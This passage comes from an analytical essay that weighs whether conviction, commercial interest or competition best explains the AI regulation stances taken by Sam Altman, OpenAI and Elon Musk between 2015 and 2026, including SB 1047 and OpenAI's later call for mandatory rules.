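Altman's conduct in 2025 is the hardest to explain as steady conviction about regulation. He thought AGI was less than four years away, so if he still wanted a licence for systems close to AGI, he should have been pressing for it harder than before.

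Commercial interest can explain nearly every position technology leaders took on AI regulation after 2022, partly because the explanation is so flexible. OpenAI's supporters and critics could each have found a business reason for it to back SB 1047 or to oppose it. The explanation is more convincing about details, such as who is exempt and which duties a company already meets, than about whether Altman thinks AI is dangerous. It does not easily explain the calls for regulation in 2015, or Musk's in 2017, when he wanted regulators to be able to stop a laboratory he was funding.

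The third reading, competition, has the opposite weakness. It explains OpenAI's position after DeepSeek well but its letter to Wiener poorly. Under Musk's race argument, a company that races reluctantly should welcome any rule that binds its competitors equally, and SB 1047 would have bound Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI along with OpenAI. Only foreign laboratories could have escaped it, and in August 2024 the American lead still looked comfortable.

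Altman seems to have believed since 2015 that powerful AI needs outside oversight, but to have let political conditions and his company's interests decide how much to ask for and when. OpenAI's renewed support for mandatory rules in 2026 is the hardest fact to explain. Lehane attributed it to a jump in capabilities, and the Hugging Face break-in gave the company direct evidence of danger. The company may also have wanted to head off something worse, because by then the government was holding back models without any published rules. OpenAI still has not asked for licensing.

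Musk's belief in the danger of AI looks steadier. He supported the one bill that dealt with it directly, at some risk to xAI, and xAI signed the European chapter on safety. But the belief has had little effect on how he uses his own power. In early 2025 he ran the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's programme of cuts to the federal government, and had far more access to a president than he'd had in the single meeting with Obama that he described in court. There is no public sign that he used that access to ask for an AI agency.
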